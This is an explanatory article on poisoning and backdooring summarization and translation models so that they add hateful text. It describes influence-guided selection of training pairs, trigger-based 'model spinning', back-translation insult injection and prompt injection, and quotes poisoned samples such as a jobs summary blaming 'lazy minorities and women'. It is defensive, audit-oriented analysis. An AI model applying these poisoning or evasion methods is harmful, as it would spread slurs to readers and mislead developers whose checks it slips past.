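# Toxic sentences in otherwise accurate AI text: how poisoned training data puts them there, why they go unnoticed, and how to audit for them

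## How a faithful summary can come to contain a hateful sentence

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone changes part of a model's training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker may want the model to insert toxic text, meaning text that is hateful, demeaning, insulting or threatening, into otherwise correct output. Researchers have studied this most closely in automatic summarization, where a model may summarize a news article accurately and then insult a group the article never blamed.

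Thota and Nilizadeh (2024), in *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, give an example of the material such an attack uses. The original text is a four-sentence summary of news about a US jobs report. The first two sentences say that unemployment fell to 8.2%, that the economy added only 120,000 jobs when forecasters had predicted 203,000, and that a financial blog reacted with dismay. The last two add that 8.2% was better than the expected 8.3%, and that according to the Associated Press the dip came mostly from Americans giving up the search for work. The altered version keeps the first two sentences word for word but replaces the last two, including the true explanation for the dip, with one sentence that claims the real reason was "lazy minorities and women".

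This text is a poisoned training example, not the output of a poisoned model. The researchers used GPT-2, an older language model that lacks its successors' safeguards, to write the toxic versions, then trained other models on them. The model outputs in the paper show other effects, namely summaries that deny what the source reported and summaries that copy it. The paper's evidence that the trained models produce toxic text consists of classifier scores.

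### What a model learns from pairs

A summarization model learns from documents paired with reference summaries, usually written by people, that show it what to produce. Developers also hold back some reference summaries and score the trained model against them, usually with ROUGE, a family of scores that count the words or word sequences a summary shares with its reference. The jobs-report example comes from MultiNews, a public collection of 44,972 clusters of news articles with human-written summaries from newser.com.

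During training the model predicts the reference summary one word at a time (strictly one token, which is a word or a piece of one). For each pair the procedure computes a loss, a measure of how badly the predictions went. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, give the standard formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

loss = −Σₜ log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, D)

Here D is the document, sₜ is the word at position t in the reference summary, and p is the probability that the model assigns to that word given the document and the summary so far. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to reduce the loss. A word with a predicted probability of one half adds about 0.7 to the loss, while a word with a predicted probability of one in a thousand adds about 6.9. Training therefore pushes the model hardest to change its predictions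 for the words it gave the lowest probability, such as an insult at the end of a jobs report.

The formula contains no term for whether D supports sₜ. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) point out that matching a reference word by word does not necessarily reward faithfulness, the degree to which the source supports what a summary says. In XSum, for example, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles, each reference summary is the introductory sentence that the journalist wrote for the article, and it often includes true details that the rest of the article lacks. Even clean pairs like these teach a model, among other things, to add material that is missing from the source, and poisoning exploits that tendency.

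Developers build most summarizers by taking a model that has already learned general language from a huge body of text (pre-training) and training it further on a smaller set of examples for one task (fine-tuning). In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, the US standards agency NIST (2025) cites an estimate of 11 trillion tokens for pre-training a model with 520 billion parameters. In their 2024 experiments, Thota and Nilizadeh fine-tuned on 2,000 pairs with inputs of about 1,000 tokens each, or roughly two million tokens of source text. In a set that small, altering just 50 pairs gives a poisoning rate (the share of training examples that the attacker has altered) of 2.5%, and each pair strongly affects the model's final behavior.

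The model learns the insult as a general practice, instead of attaching it to one article about unemployment, because a hostile sentence after an accurate report is what the altered pairs have in common. Their documents cover different events, so much of what the model could learn from one is of little use for the next. The adjustments that make the hostile sentence more probable keep pushing in the same direction, so they accumulate. By the end of training, the model can summarize a new article in two accurate sentences and then assign a high probability to an insult as the next one.

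Poisoned training pairs don't always make a model print insults. Suppose that one pair in ten ends in an insult and nothing in the documents marks which. A model that fitted this data perfectly would give the insulting continuation a probability of about one in ten, and a system that always chose the likeliest continuation might never print it. But real training doesn't match this ideal, and the experiments found high toxicity scores from a poisoning rate of 15%, so this calculation is a poor guide to safety. The attackers in those experiments also calculated an influence score for each pair, an estimate of how much it changed what the model learned, and altered the pairs with the highest scores rather than choosing at random.

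Clean training data produces a harmless version of the same effect. In *SummVis* (2021), which describes a tool for inspecting summaries, Vig, Kryściński and colleagues ran four summarizers on a news article written in the first person. Both of the models trained on XSum opened with a stock phrase about a "series of letters from African-American journalists" and attached an invented columnist to it, though the article gave no basis for either. From this one case, Vig and colleagues suggest that both models had memorized a pattern in the XSum summaries. *Lexical Repetitions Lead to Rote Learning* (2023) reports a similar error that every model it tested made on the same document. They all added an investigation into Russian meddling, an event that XSum's training summaries mention repeatedly. Repetition in the reference summaries seems to have been enough to produce these errors, without anyone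 planting the phrases.

The threat applies to abstractive summaries, which rephrase the source in new sentences. An extractive summary only copies sentences from the source, so the system that produces it can't invent an insult. The distinction is less clear in practice because abstractive models also draw heavily on the lead sentences, the first few sentences of a document, where news writers put the main facts. Poisoning can shift a model further toward copying, and some detection methods use this side effect.

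### How the poison reaches a working system

An attacker can release a poisoned dataset and wait for developers to train on it. The attacker doesn't control the training, so the altered pairs of documents and summaries have to survive whatever inspection the developer does. In their 2026 paper, Thota and Nilizadeh assume an attacker who changes only the summaries, leaves the source documents alone, and keeps the altered summaries fluent and close in style to the clean ones. The jobs-report insult is fluent enough, but anyone who read that pair would catch it, so the attacker relies on many pairs going unread. Larger collections can be poisoned in other ways. Some datasets are published as lists of web addresses, and NIST notes that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace the content of their pages.

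The attacker can also do the fine-tuning and release the finished model. NIST classes this separately, as model poisoning, because the attacker controls the model's parameters, not just some of its data. The attacker doesn't have to get past a developer's data checks and can choose any poisoning rate. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* (2025), an entry in a widely used list of security risks for language-model applications, lists toxic content among the common results of poisoning and warns about models from shared repositories. Many organizations build on models they did not train, so one poisoned release can reach many products.

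A defender who has the dataset can search it for the offending pairs, remove them and train the model again. If the defender has only downloaded the model, they can do little except run it on many documents and study the output. Further fine-tuning on clean data may not remove the planted behavior either. NIST cites research in which such behavior in a pre-trained model survived the user's own fine-tuning.

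The planted behavior may also be conditional. A backdoor is planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a particular word, name or phrase. For example, a backdoored summarizer might treat every article properly except those that mention a certain politician. Trigger-free poisoning, as in the jobs-report example, changes a model's behavior on ordinary inputs, so a test on ordinary articles can expose it if the test checks for toxicity. A backdoor can pass the same test because the tester is unlikely to include the trigger by chance, but its drawback for the attacker is that it does damage only on inputs that contain the trigger.

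### Three other ways a summary turns hateful

Finding an insult in a summary is not enough to show that someone poisoned the model. Other causes produce similar results and require different remedies.

The document being summarized may contain hidden instructions. A language model receives its instructions and the document as one stretch of text, so a sentence buried in a web page ("add the following remark to any summary") can work as a command. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. According to NIST, they have used it to make systems produce arbitrarily incorrect summaries and give responses of the attacker's choosing. The attacker needs control of the document but does not alter the training data, so the insult disappears when the same model summarizes a different document.

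A false web page can also be the source. Many assistants search the web or a private database before answering and add what they find to the model's input, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who gets a fabricated page into the search results can shape the answer without a hidden command, because the model repeats the page's false claim. NIST lists attacks that need only one planted document. The resulting summary can be entirely faithful to what the system retrieved. Because the fault is in the page, the fix is to remove it from the index.

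Definitions of "poisoning" vary. NIST uses "knowledge base poisoning" for planting documents in a retrieval database, and OWASP includes prompt injection among its example scenarios for data poisoning. The narrow sense, a change to training data, is more useful for tracing a fault because retraining or replacing the model helps only when the fault comes from such a change.

Lastly, the hateful language may come from the source. An article about a politician's speech may quote a slur, and a good summary may have to report it. A reported slur is not added toxicity, which is toxic content in an output that has no counterpart in the source text. A borderline case is a summary that states as fact a slur the article attributes to the politician. Only the endorsement has no counterpart in the source, so it seems right to treat the endorsement as added.

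An auditor can separate most of these cases by giving the suspect model a bland document from a trusted source, with retrieval switched off. If an insult still appears, it must come from the model or the developer's instructions. One clean result proves little, though, because a poisoned model may produce insults only some of the time, and a backdoored one only when the trigger is present.

### Toxicity and faithfulness are separate properties

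The hostile sentence in the jobs-report example is both offensive and unsupported, but these faults occur independently, so a check for one can miss the other. The summary that correctly reports a politician's slur is toxic but faithful. Maynez and colleagues give an example of the reverse, in which a model summarized an article on Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The summary called him "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" and said he had won the election. It is badly unfaithful, but no toxicity classifier would flag it.

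Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) used separate tools to find toxic summaries and factual errors in training data. For toxicity, they used a guard model, a classifier that labels text as safe or as belonging to a category of harm such as hate or threats. The guard model was applied only to the summary, so it treated a quoted slur and an invented one alike. They then compared each flagged summary with its source and counted it as suspicious if the source was neutral. For factual errors, they used AlignScore, which scores from 0 to 1 how well the document supports the summary. They treated a document-summary pair as suspect if it failed any one of their checks.

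A faithfulness check compares the summary with its source, so it should flag the insult, which Maynez and colleagues would class as an extrinsic hallucination, meaning content that nobody could infer from the document. (An intrinsic hallucination misuses material that is in the document.) But the check may also flag many less harmful errors. Maynez and colleagues had trained annotators examine single-sentence summaries of 500 XSum articles, and more than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations of either kind. Current models do much better than the ones they tested in 2020. Still, a score for unsupported content is not weighted by harm, so a wrong first name and a slur against a whole group may lower it by the same amount. If a checker gives one score for the whole summary, two accurate sentences can also partly offset the effect of a hateful one on that score.

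## Experiments that poison summarization models with toxic summaries

Most of the evidence that poisoning can make a summarizer insult people comes from two studies by Thota and Nilizadeh. They tested models that were already several years old in the first study, published in 2024, and a wider range that included newer models in the second, published in June 2026. The poisoning in both studies needs no trigger, so the poisoned models should misbehave on ordinary documents. The studies provide good evidence that poisoned training pairs change how a model summarizes, but little evidence of how often such a model prints a hateful sentence.

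### The 2024 experiments

The researchers fine-tuned three pre-trained models, BART-Large, T5-Small and Pegasus-Large, on 2,000 examples from MultiNews and, separately, on 2,000 from Multi-XScience, a collection of scientific papers with summaries of about 116 words. They then altered between 50 and 1,000 of the 2,000 summaries, a poisoning rate of 2.5% to 50%, fine-tuned on the altered set and tested the resulting models on 2,000 documents.

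To decide which pairs to alter, they first fine-tuned each model on clean data and computed an influence score for the training pairs. Their 2026 paper gives the standard formula, here in simplified notation:

influence(i, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(i)

L(i) is the model's loss on training pair i, and L(t) is its loss on a test pair t. ∇ is the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. H is a matrix of second derivatives, which records how those rates change as the parameters change. The product estimates how much the loss on t would change if training gave pair i slightly more weight. A large positive or negative value means that pair i strongly influenced how the model handles t. H would have 1.6 × 10¹⁷ entries for a model with 400 million parameters, so the researchers used an approximation inspired by the published method DataInf.

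This selection step may have made the attack look stronger than it would be in practice. The researchers computed influence using each dataset's test set and then measured the damage on test documents, so they probably altered the pairs that mattered most for those documents. A real attacker would seldom have the victim's test documents, though similar public articles might work nearly as well. The study also didn't compare these pairs with randomly chosen ones, so it's unclear how much the influence scores contributed. A high score doesn't guarantee that the altered pair will matter as much, because the score is based on the original summary, which the attacker replaces.

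For the toxic attack, the researchers used GPT-2 to add hostile text to the chosen summaries. They scored the results with Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that rates text from 0 to 1 on several attributes, and focused on Severe Toxicity, the attribute meant for the most extreme language. The altered training summaries averaged 0.68. At poisoning rates of 15% and above, the poisoned models' summaries averaged between 0.5 and 0.7. The paper gives no toxicity scores for lower rates.

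The other attack used GPT-3.5 to reverse the sentiment of the chosen summaries. Thota and Nilizadeh give an example from a model trained on MultiNews after 10% of the training summaries had been reversed. Its summary of an article about a theft of rare books in London contradicted almost every fact in the article. In the summary, the thieves "have not stolen" the books and did not cut holes in the roof, and a dealer "does not tell Sky News" the words that the summary then quotes.

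To count such reversals, the researchers matched each summary sentence with a sentence in the source and ran a sentiment classifier on both. They found fewer reversals in the models trained on toxic summaries, with a noticeable effect only after 15% poisoning. They attribute the difference to where the changes fall. A sentiment-reversing rewrite changes the whole summary, so every sentence trains the model to contradict the source. A toxic rewrite adds its insult at the end, so the opening sentences still train the model to report accurately. The insult may also correspond to nothing in the source, which makes it hard to catch by comparing matched sentences.

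The most detailed numbers come from a transfer test, in which the researchers used one model's influence scores to choose which pairs to alter, then trained a different model on the altered data. The table gives the lowest and highest results across twelve combinations of models and datasets.

| Poisoning rate | Summaries with inverted sentiment, sentiment-reversing attack | Summaries with inverted sentiment, toxic attack |
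|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6–59% | 2–5% |
| 20% | 34–80% | 4–8% |
| 30% | 75–89% | 11–38% |
| 40% | 81–91% | 53–69% |
| 50% | 84–94% | 73–83% |

The right-hand column shows the share of summaries whose sentiment was inverted, not the share that contained toxic text. The average toxicity score was between 0.5 and 0.7 at a poisoning rate of 15% and stayed in that range at higher rates, while inversions were below 8% at a rate of 20% and then climbed past 70%. It is unclear why toxic poisoning eventually inverted so many summaries. Perhaps the classifier matched hostile endings to neutral or cheerful source sentences, or perhaps GPT-2 changed more of the training summaries than the one printed example suggests.

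In the transfer test, results on the second model differed by only about 5–10% from results on the model used to compute the influence scores, so an attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset doesn't need to know which model a developer will train on it.

### The shift toward copying

The 2024 study also found that the models copied more sentences from their sources as the poisoning rate rose, although the attacker had not written this behavior into the altered summaries. BART-Large began to do so when 7.5% of the data was poisoned, and T5 and Pegasus at 10%. The study describes this shift in discussing the sentiment-reversing attack, so this finding alone doesn't establish that toxic summaries have the same effect.

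Their printed example concerns an article about photographs stolen from celebrities. The clean model rephrased the article and got a central fact wrong, reporting that two of the victims had posted the photographs themselves. The poisoned model built its summary almost entirely from the article's own sentences and avoided that mistake, so a faithfulness check should have scored its summary higher. This is only one case, but it shows that a poisoned model won't always look less reliable than a clean one.

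In 2026, Thota and Nilizadeh measured the shift for toxic poisoning too. They used a language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical sentences and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For a summary of m sentences, the score is:

extractiveness = (1/m) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(sⱼ, dᵢ)

The formula measures how similar each summary sentence sⱼ is to its closest match dᵢ in the document, then averages these similarities over the summary. The clean models scored about 0.59 to 0.71. After 10% poisoning, they scored 0.77 to 0.90, and the toxic and factual attacks produced the largest increases.

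The increase in extractiveness needs reconciling with the claim that the same models write toxic text, because a copied sentence can't contain an invented insult. Suppose a three-sentence summary has an extractiveness of 0.85. Even if two of its sentences are exact copies and score 1 each, the third must score 0.55, which is possible for an insult only if it stays fairly close to the article's subject. A longer summary can include a less related insult, since nine copied sentences and one insult that scores 0.2 still average 0.92. The increase is therefore equally compatible with summaries that copy the article and then end in an insult and with summaries that only copy it. It is good evidence that poisoning changed the models but weak evidence that they write insults.

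In 2024, the researchers left the cause of the shift to future work. In the later paper, they suggest that poisoning makes a model depend more on the opening of a document, and they based one of their detection methods on this idea.

### The 2026 experiments

The 2024 models were small and dated, so the results might not carry over to newer ones. The 2026 study partly addresses this by keeping BART, T5 and Pegasus and adding FLAN-T5-Large and five models of the type behind current chatbots: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 13B. These are still modest systems with downloadable parameters, which the researchers needed for their influence calculations. The study has no results for the large commercial models that many people use for summaries.

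The study also uses a broader range of data. It reuses MultiNews and Multi-XScience and adds news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, an encyclopedic collection called WikiSum, and two collections of research papers. The researchers fine-tuned on sets of 2,000 to 30,000 examples, because a single altered pair should matter less in a larger set. They describe attacks at poisoning rates of 5% to 20%, although elsewhere the paper gives the range as 2.5% to 50%.

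They tested four attack aims. Two of them, reversing sentiment and adding toxic text, come from the earlier study. In the factual attack, GPT-5-mini changed one name, place, date or number in each chosen summary and kept the wording otherwise similar. In the bias attack, the same model made small edits to how a summary portrays a group, for example by giving men the leadership roles more often. These edits can demean people without any sentence that a toxicity classifier would flag, so they are harder to notice than an appended insult and arguably closer to what a patient attacker would want.

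The study's main attack result is that extractiveness changed in all nine models, which suggests that the 2024 finding was not limited to older systems. The study is less helpful on toxicity because it reports how much of each planted behavior a repair method removed, but not how often the poisoned models showed that behavior before the repair.

The paper prints one summary from a poisoned model, again from the sentiment attack. The source article describes an earthquake in Turkey that killed at least 47 people and forced thousands to spend the night outdoors in freezing temperatures. After 10% poisoning, the model reported "positive developments" and wrote that thousands were enjoying outdoor camping. The example shows that a model trained on altered data can write fluent falsehoods about a new article. As in 2024, the paper includes no toxic summary written by a poisoned model.

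### What the toxicity averages leave open

An average toxicity score is a poor substitute for a count of toxic summaries. If a model writes 2,000 summaries with an average score of 0.5, half of them might score 1 and the other half 0, which would mean that half contain extreme abuse. Or all 2,000 might score exactly 0.5, which would mean that the classifier didn't clearly mark any of them as toxic or non-toxic.

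The averages are also surprisingly high. At a poisoning rate of 15%, the toxic summaries contribute only about 0.10 to the average toxicity of the whole training set (0.15 × 0.68), yet the trained models' summaries averaged at least 0.5. If an insulting output scored 0.68, like the training examples, and a clean one scored 0, about 74% of outputs would have to be insulting to produce an average of 0.5. Even if every output were insulting, the average couldn't reach 0.7. Either the models amplified the toxicity in their training data about fivefold, or the scores partly reflect something other than planted insults. The paper doesn't give an average for the same models trained on clean data, and without that baseline it's hard to tell these explanations apart.

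Perspective API adds to the uncertainty. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. They point out that its scores don't correspond to how common or severe toxicity is. Jigsaw normalized the scores against a dataset that was half toxic, so a score reflects the classifier's confidence under the assumption that half of all texts are toxic. That assumption is far from true of news summaries.

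They also report that the service scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit that its published documentation omits, so an insult at the end of a longer summary would go unscored. The toxic jobs-report summary, at about 410 characters, would fit, but a typical Multi-XScience summary of 116 words would run well past the limit. Thota and Nilizadeh don't specify whether they submitted whole summaries or single sentences. If they submitted whole summaries, the high averages must come mostly from text near the beginning, which is hard to reconcile with insults added at the end. If they submitted sentences one at a time, the limit would rarely apply, but the averages would depend on how they combined the sentence scores.

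Perspective's scores also call for caution because they can miss insults that rely on bias or stereotypes. *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2025) tested Perspective's general toxicity score on chatbot replies, counting a reply as toxic at 0.5 or above. The score caught only about half of the replies that expressed a biased or stereotyped opinion about a person or group. The jobs-report insult is of that type, so a low score for a summary would not show that the summary was harmless. The training summaries' average score of 0.68 suggests that many of them used cruder language than the printed example.

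Rescoring the summaries with Perspective API will not settle these questions. The service will remain active only until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw has already retrained the classifier without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues describe one case in which a later version labeled 49% fewer prompts toxic in a well-known set. A new test would need a classifier with a fixed version, a stated threshold and, preferably, people to read a sample of the outputs.

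### A comparison with chatbots

In the *Optimus* experiments, Cheruvu and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of BART, Meta's BlenderBot and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat on ordinary conversations mixed with toxic ones. They then gave each chatbot 1,000 toxic and 1,000 non-toxic conversations to continue. They reported the percentage of replies that a classifier trained for the task labeled toxic, averaged over three training runs.

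When offensive conversations made up 30% of the training data, the share of toxic replies to toxic conversations rose from 8.8% to 50.8% for Llama 2 Chat, from 2.5% to 22.8% for BART and from 4.6% to 14.2% for BlenderBot. A separate test used subtler material, such as replies that agree with a hateful remark or ignore signs that a user may harm themselves. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the three chatbots' share of toxic replies in that test rose from 10–13% to 60–80%. The true figures may be higher, because the researchers tuned their classifiers to avoid false alarms, and each classifier detected only about 60% of the toxic replies in its own evaluation.

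When the conversation was not toxic, however, the share of toxic replies was about zero. A difference in training data probably explains why this result doesn't match the claim that poisoned summarizers insult people on ordinary news. In the chatbot data, toxic replies came from toxic datasets and ordinary replies came from friendly small talk, so the model could learn from the conversation which kind of reply to give. In the summarization data, the attacker attached insults to ordinary articles, so the model could not tell from the article whether an insult should follow.

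Both results can therefore be true, and trigger-free toxic summarization remains plausible. But the chatbot study shows that a model trained on a large amount of toxic text will not necessarily be toxic everywhere. A single average can hide this. If Cheruvu and colleagues had pooled the two kinds of conversation, Llama 2 Chat's figure would have been about 25%, which doesn't describe its behavior in either kind.

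### Whether ROUGE stays the same

A poisoned summarizer is most dangerous if it passes the developer's usual tests. In their 2026 threat model, Thota and Nilizadeh assume the attacker tries to keep ROUGE and similar scores normal, and they say their attacks preserve those scores. But neither of their papers gives ROUGE scores for the same model trained once on clean data and once on poisoned data.

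The ROUGE results in the 2024 paper come from a different attack, in which the researchers altered the documents given to a clean model. Changes such as deleted letters or reordered sentences lowered BART-Large's MultiNews score on ROUGE-1, which counts single shared words, from 0.325 to between 0.151 and 0.274. The 2026 paper compares scores before and after repair, so the changes it reports, of 0.003 to 0.005, measure the effect of the repair.

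The 2026 comparison of repair methods contains one indirect hint about whether poisoning affects ROUGE scores. It lists a ROUGE-1 change of 0.000 for deleting the poisoned pairs and retraining from scratch. If that change is measured against the poisoned model, then the poisoned and clean models scored about the same. But the baseline may be the retrained model itself, in which case the change is zero by definition.

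Whether a ROUGE check catches the poisoning probably depends on the attack. In the earthquake example, the poisoned summary contains only 9 of the 26 words in the clean model's summary, so a model that regularly wrote like this should score much lower on ROUGE. A correct summary with one hostile sentence at the end would lose much less, since most of its words still match. The shift toward copying makes the effect on ROUGE harder to predict because it changes the wording of the accurate sentences too. I would guess that toxic poisoning often gets past a ROUGE check, but these two studies mostly assert this rather than demonstrate it.

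If a developer unknowingly downloads a poisoned dataset and sets aside part of it for testing, some of the reference summaries in the test set will also contain insults. A model would then score slightly higher on ROUGE for reproducing them.

### Whether an attacker could poison this much data

The poisoning rates in these experiments are high for someone who has to slip altered pairs into another person's dataset. At 15%, the lowest rate for which the 2024 study reports toxic outputs, 300 of the 2,000 summaries are poisoned. In the largest 2026 training sets, a rate of 5% means 1,500 altered summaries. A developer who read 20 randomly chosen pairs would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one poisoned summary at the 15% rate, and about a 40% chance at 2.5%. Automatic screening should help too, since developers could look for the same score of 0.68 that the researchers cite to show that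 their training summaries were toxic enough.

An attacker who releases a finished model can use a high poisoning rate. Cheruvu and colleagues also describe a case with no attacker, in which a developer collects conversations from a forum that already contains a lot of abuse. This is a serious concern for chatbots, but less so for summarizers trained on professionally written news summaries.

Much lower poisoning rates may be enough in some settings. Cheruvu and colleagues cite *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* as evidence that poisoning 1% of the training set can make a chatbot produce toxic replies. Neither summarization study reports the toxicity of outputs at a poisoning rate close to 1%.

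## Experiments in which a chosen name or phrase sets off the toxic text

A backdoored summarizer produces abusive text only when its input contains the trigger. Researchers had built and measured such models by 2021, three years before Thota and Nilizadeh published their trigger-free attack. The models were small even then, so most of these results are now only of historical interest. But unlike the trigger-free studies, the early work gives ROUGE and toxicity scores for the same summarizer trained with and without the attack.

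### How model spinning works

In *Spinning Language Models for Propaganda-As-A-Service*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) trained summarizers to slant a summary whenever the article contains a chosen word, a technique they called model spinning. Because an article has many acceptable summaries, an attacker can push a model toward the ones with a certain tone and still get a usable summary. Earlier backdoors in text generators mostly inserted a fixed string, which tends to look out of place.

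The attacker starts with a summarizer and a classifier that already rates text for toxicity. The attacker copies each training article and its reference summary, picks a name that occurs in both, and replaces it with the trigger in the copies. If the trigger appeared only in the article, the summarizer would learn to leave it out of its summaries. The summarizer then processes the original article and the altered copy, and the classifier scores both outputs. The classifier is frozen, meaning that its parameters don't change during training, so its score can improve only if the summarizer's output changes.

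Training calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss, but a tiny change usually has no effect on which word the summarizer outputs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore connected the summarizer to the classifier without choosing a word. At each position, the summarizer gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, and the classifier receives an average of all those words' numerical representations, weighted by probability. If the probability of an insult rises from 2% to 3%, this average moves slightly toward the insult and the toxicity score changes slightly too, so the training procedure can calculate which way to adjust each parameter.

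In simplified notation, the loss is:

loss = α·S(x, y) + (1 − α)·C(x\*, toxic) + (1/c)·[α·S(x\*, y) + (1 − α)·C(x, not toxic)]

Here x is the original article, x\* is the copy with the trigger, and y is the reference summary. S is the usual summarization loss, which is low when the model gives the words of the reference summary a high probability. C is low when the classifier gives the model's output the label in the brackets. The parts of the formula do the following:

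- S(x, y) trains the model to summarize ordinary articles well.
- C(x\*, toxic) trains it to write toxic text when the trigger is present.
- S(x\*, y) keeps the summary of a triggered article close to the reference, so that the model can't satisfy the classifier with a string of abuse.
- C(x, not toxic) discourages toxic text when the trigger is absent.

The number α sets the balance between good summaries and toxic ones, and c, which the researchers set to 4, reduces the weight of the last two parts. In the toxicity experiments they left out C(x, not toxic) because their classifier had no label for non-toxic text. The omission made little difference to the summaries of ordinary articles.

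### What the spun models wrote

The main experiments used a 140-million-parameter version of BART and the BBC articles in XSum. The table gives ROUGE-1 and the classifier's score for the planted property, both on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Planted property | ROUGE-1, clean model | ROUGE-1, spun model, no trigger | ROUGE-1, spun model, trigger | Classifier, clean model | Classifier, spun model, no trigger | Classifier, spun model, trigger |
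|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General toxicity | 41.7 | 41.9 | 40.3 | 31.3 | 31.3 | 48.9 |
| Insults | 41.7 | 41.9 | 38.0 | 8.4 | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Negative sentiment | 41.7 | 41.9 | 41.2 | 58.8 | 58.8 | 73.6 |
| Positive sentiment | 41.7 | 41.9 | 40.2 | 41.2 | 40.3 | 65.3 |

A developer who tested either toxic model on ordinary articles would have seen a ROUGE score slightly above the clean model's. Even on articles with the trigger, the score fell by only 1.4 points for general toxicity and 3.7 for insults. Some of that drop comes from the change to the articles themselves, since a clean model's score also fell, from 41.63 to 41.01, when the researchers replaced one word of each article with the trigger.

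The toxicity scores are harder to interpret. The clean model scored 31.3 for general toxicity on summaries of BBC news, so the score can't be the share of summaries that a reader would call toxic. The same classifier guided the training and measured the result, so the model may have learned wording that raises the score without sounding much worse to a person. Using a second classifier to measure the result would have been a fairer test. The increase of 17.6 points shows that the trigger changed the model's wording, but not how many summaries became abusive.

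In one printed example, the source article reports that a three-year-old lion escaped from South Africa's Karoo National Park and mentions that a lion at a different park had killed an American tourist the week before. When the article contained the trigger, the model spun for insults called the escaped lion lazy, and the model spun for general toxicity called it a rapist. Both summaries still reported the escape. The hostile word has no basis in the article, but it takes up so little of each summary that it barely affects the ROUGE score.

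Other spun summaries of the same article changed the facts. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had also trained models to write on the themes of success and disaster. The disaster model mixed up the two lions and wrote that the escape had wrecked a tourist's life. The success model called the escape a "success story" that park officials were reporting. The toxic models could also invent things. In a summary of an article about an election in the Scottish town of Livingston, the insult model accused the Scottish National Party of debasing the area in the early 1990s, a period the article never discusses.

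An earlier version of the work, *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021), gives a similar example from a model spun for positive sentiment. Without the trigger, the model wrote that Michelin had bought a tire-fitting business for an undisclosed sum, but with the trigger it gave the price as £1.5 billion. The researchers acknowledge that ROUGE doesn't measure truthfulness and argue that propaganda needs only to be plausible. An auditor therefore can't assume that spinning a summary changes only its tone and leaves the facts accurate.

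The lion examples also show that the attacker has little control over who gets insulted. The classifier rewards toxic wording of any kind, and nothing in the loss requires the insult to be about the trigger. A model spun on a politician's name might insult the politician, an opponent or an animal in the same article. An attacker who wanted to demean one group would need a classifier that recognizes hostility toward that group.

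The attacker has much more freedom in choosing the trigger. The researchers tried fifteen triggers for positive sentiment, and the score rose by 8 to 30 points. Invented names such as "Marsha Mellow" worked about as well as common words such as "Twitter", so the attacker doesn't need a collection of existing articles about the target. The dataset mattered more in some cases. On Newsroom, a collection from 38 publishers, the trigger raised the score by only 2.5 points and ROUGE-1 fell by 3.7.

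### From a spun model to a poisoned dataset

In NIST's terms, model spinning is model poisoning rather than data poisoning, because the attacker has to control the training to add the classifier. In the earlier paper, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov explain that they didn't just alter the training data because they would have needed many slanted summaries of articles that mention the trigger. They assumed that people would have to write these by hand, since a machine that could write them was what the attack was meant to produce. This obstacle has mostly disappeared. Thota and Nilizadeh had GPT-2 write their toxic training summaries, and current models write far better text.

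In 2021, a spun model could already generate the missing summaries. In the later paper, the researchers inserted the trigger into XSum's training articles and used a model spun for positive sentiment to summarize them. They kept the 79,960 summaries, out of 204,045, that were positive enough and had a ROUGE-1 score of at least 30. They added these to clean training data and fine-tuned a fresh model on the mixture. If the clean data was the whole XSum training set, the poisoning rate was about 28%.

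The fresh model picked up roughly half of the original effect. Its positive-sentiment score on triggered articles was 53.7, compared with 65.3 for the spun model and 41.2 for a clean one. Its ROUGE-1 score was 41.5 without the trigger and 40.6 with it. The filter had removed the worst summaries, so the poisoned data scored well on ROUGE, the usual measure, and a developer who screened it that way would have kept it. The researchers didn't repeat this test with toxic text. A toxicity filter would be more likely to catch toxic summaries than a sentiment filter would be to catch cheerful ones.

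In two tests, they also found that a victim's own training removed most of the spin, but not all of it. When they fine-tuned a spun summarizer further on clean XSum data, its sentiment score on triggered articles dropped to 44.8, only 3.6 points above the clean model's. When they planted the spin during pre-training, before the victim trained the model to summarize, an increase of 6.4 points remained.

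### Insults beside names in translations

An attacker who can only contribute text has to work through the victim's normal training process. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) did this with German-to-English machine translation in *Putting words into the system's mouth*. Their attack makes the system add a chosen word next to a chosen name, for example translating a plain German mention of Albert Einstein as "dopey Albert Einstein".

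The attack exploits back-translation, a common way to get more training data. Pairs of translated sentences are scarce, so developers building a German-to-English translator take ordinary English sentences, have a second system translate them into German, and train on the resulting pairs. An attacker can place English sentences containing an insult on websites where developers collect text. The second system normally translates the insult too, and the pair does no harm. But translation systems sometimes drop a word, and if that word is the insult, only the English side of the pair contains it. Training on that pair teaches the German-to-English translator to add the insult when the German text doesn't contain it.

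Wang and colleagues compared two versions of the attack. The simple version added insulting sentences to the English text, while the filtered version first ran the sentences through a translation system and kept only those whose insult disappeared in translation. With 1,024 poisoned sentences, about 0.5% of the English-only text in a small training set, the simple version put "dopey" into 69% of the test translations that should have mentioned Einstein, and the filtered version put it into 50%. Both versions put "madman" into 92–93% of those about Van Gogh. For "flat earth", the simple version failed, at 2.6%, because both words are common and the training data already contained many correct translations of them. The filtered version reached 40%.

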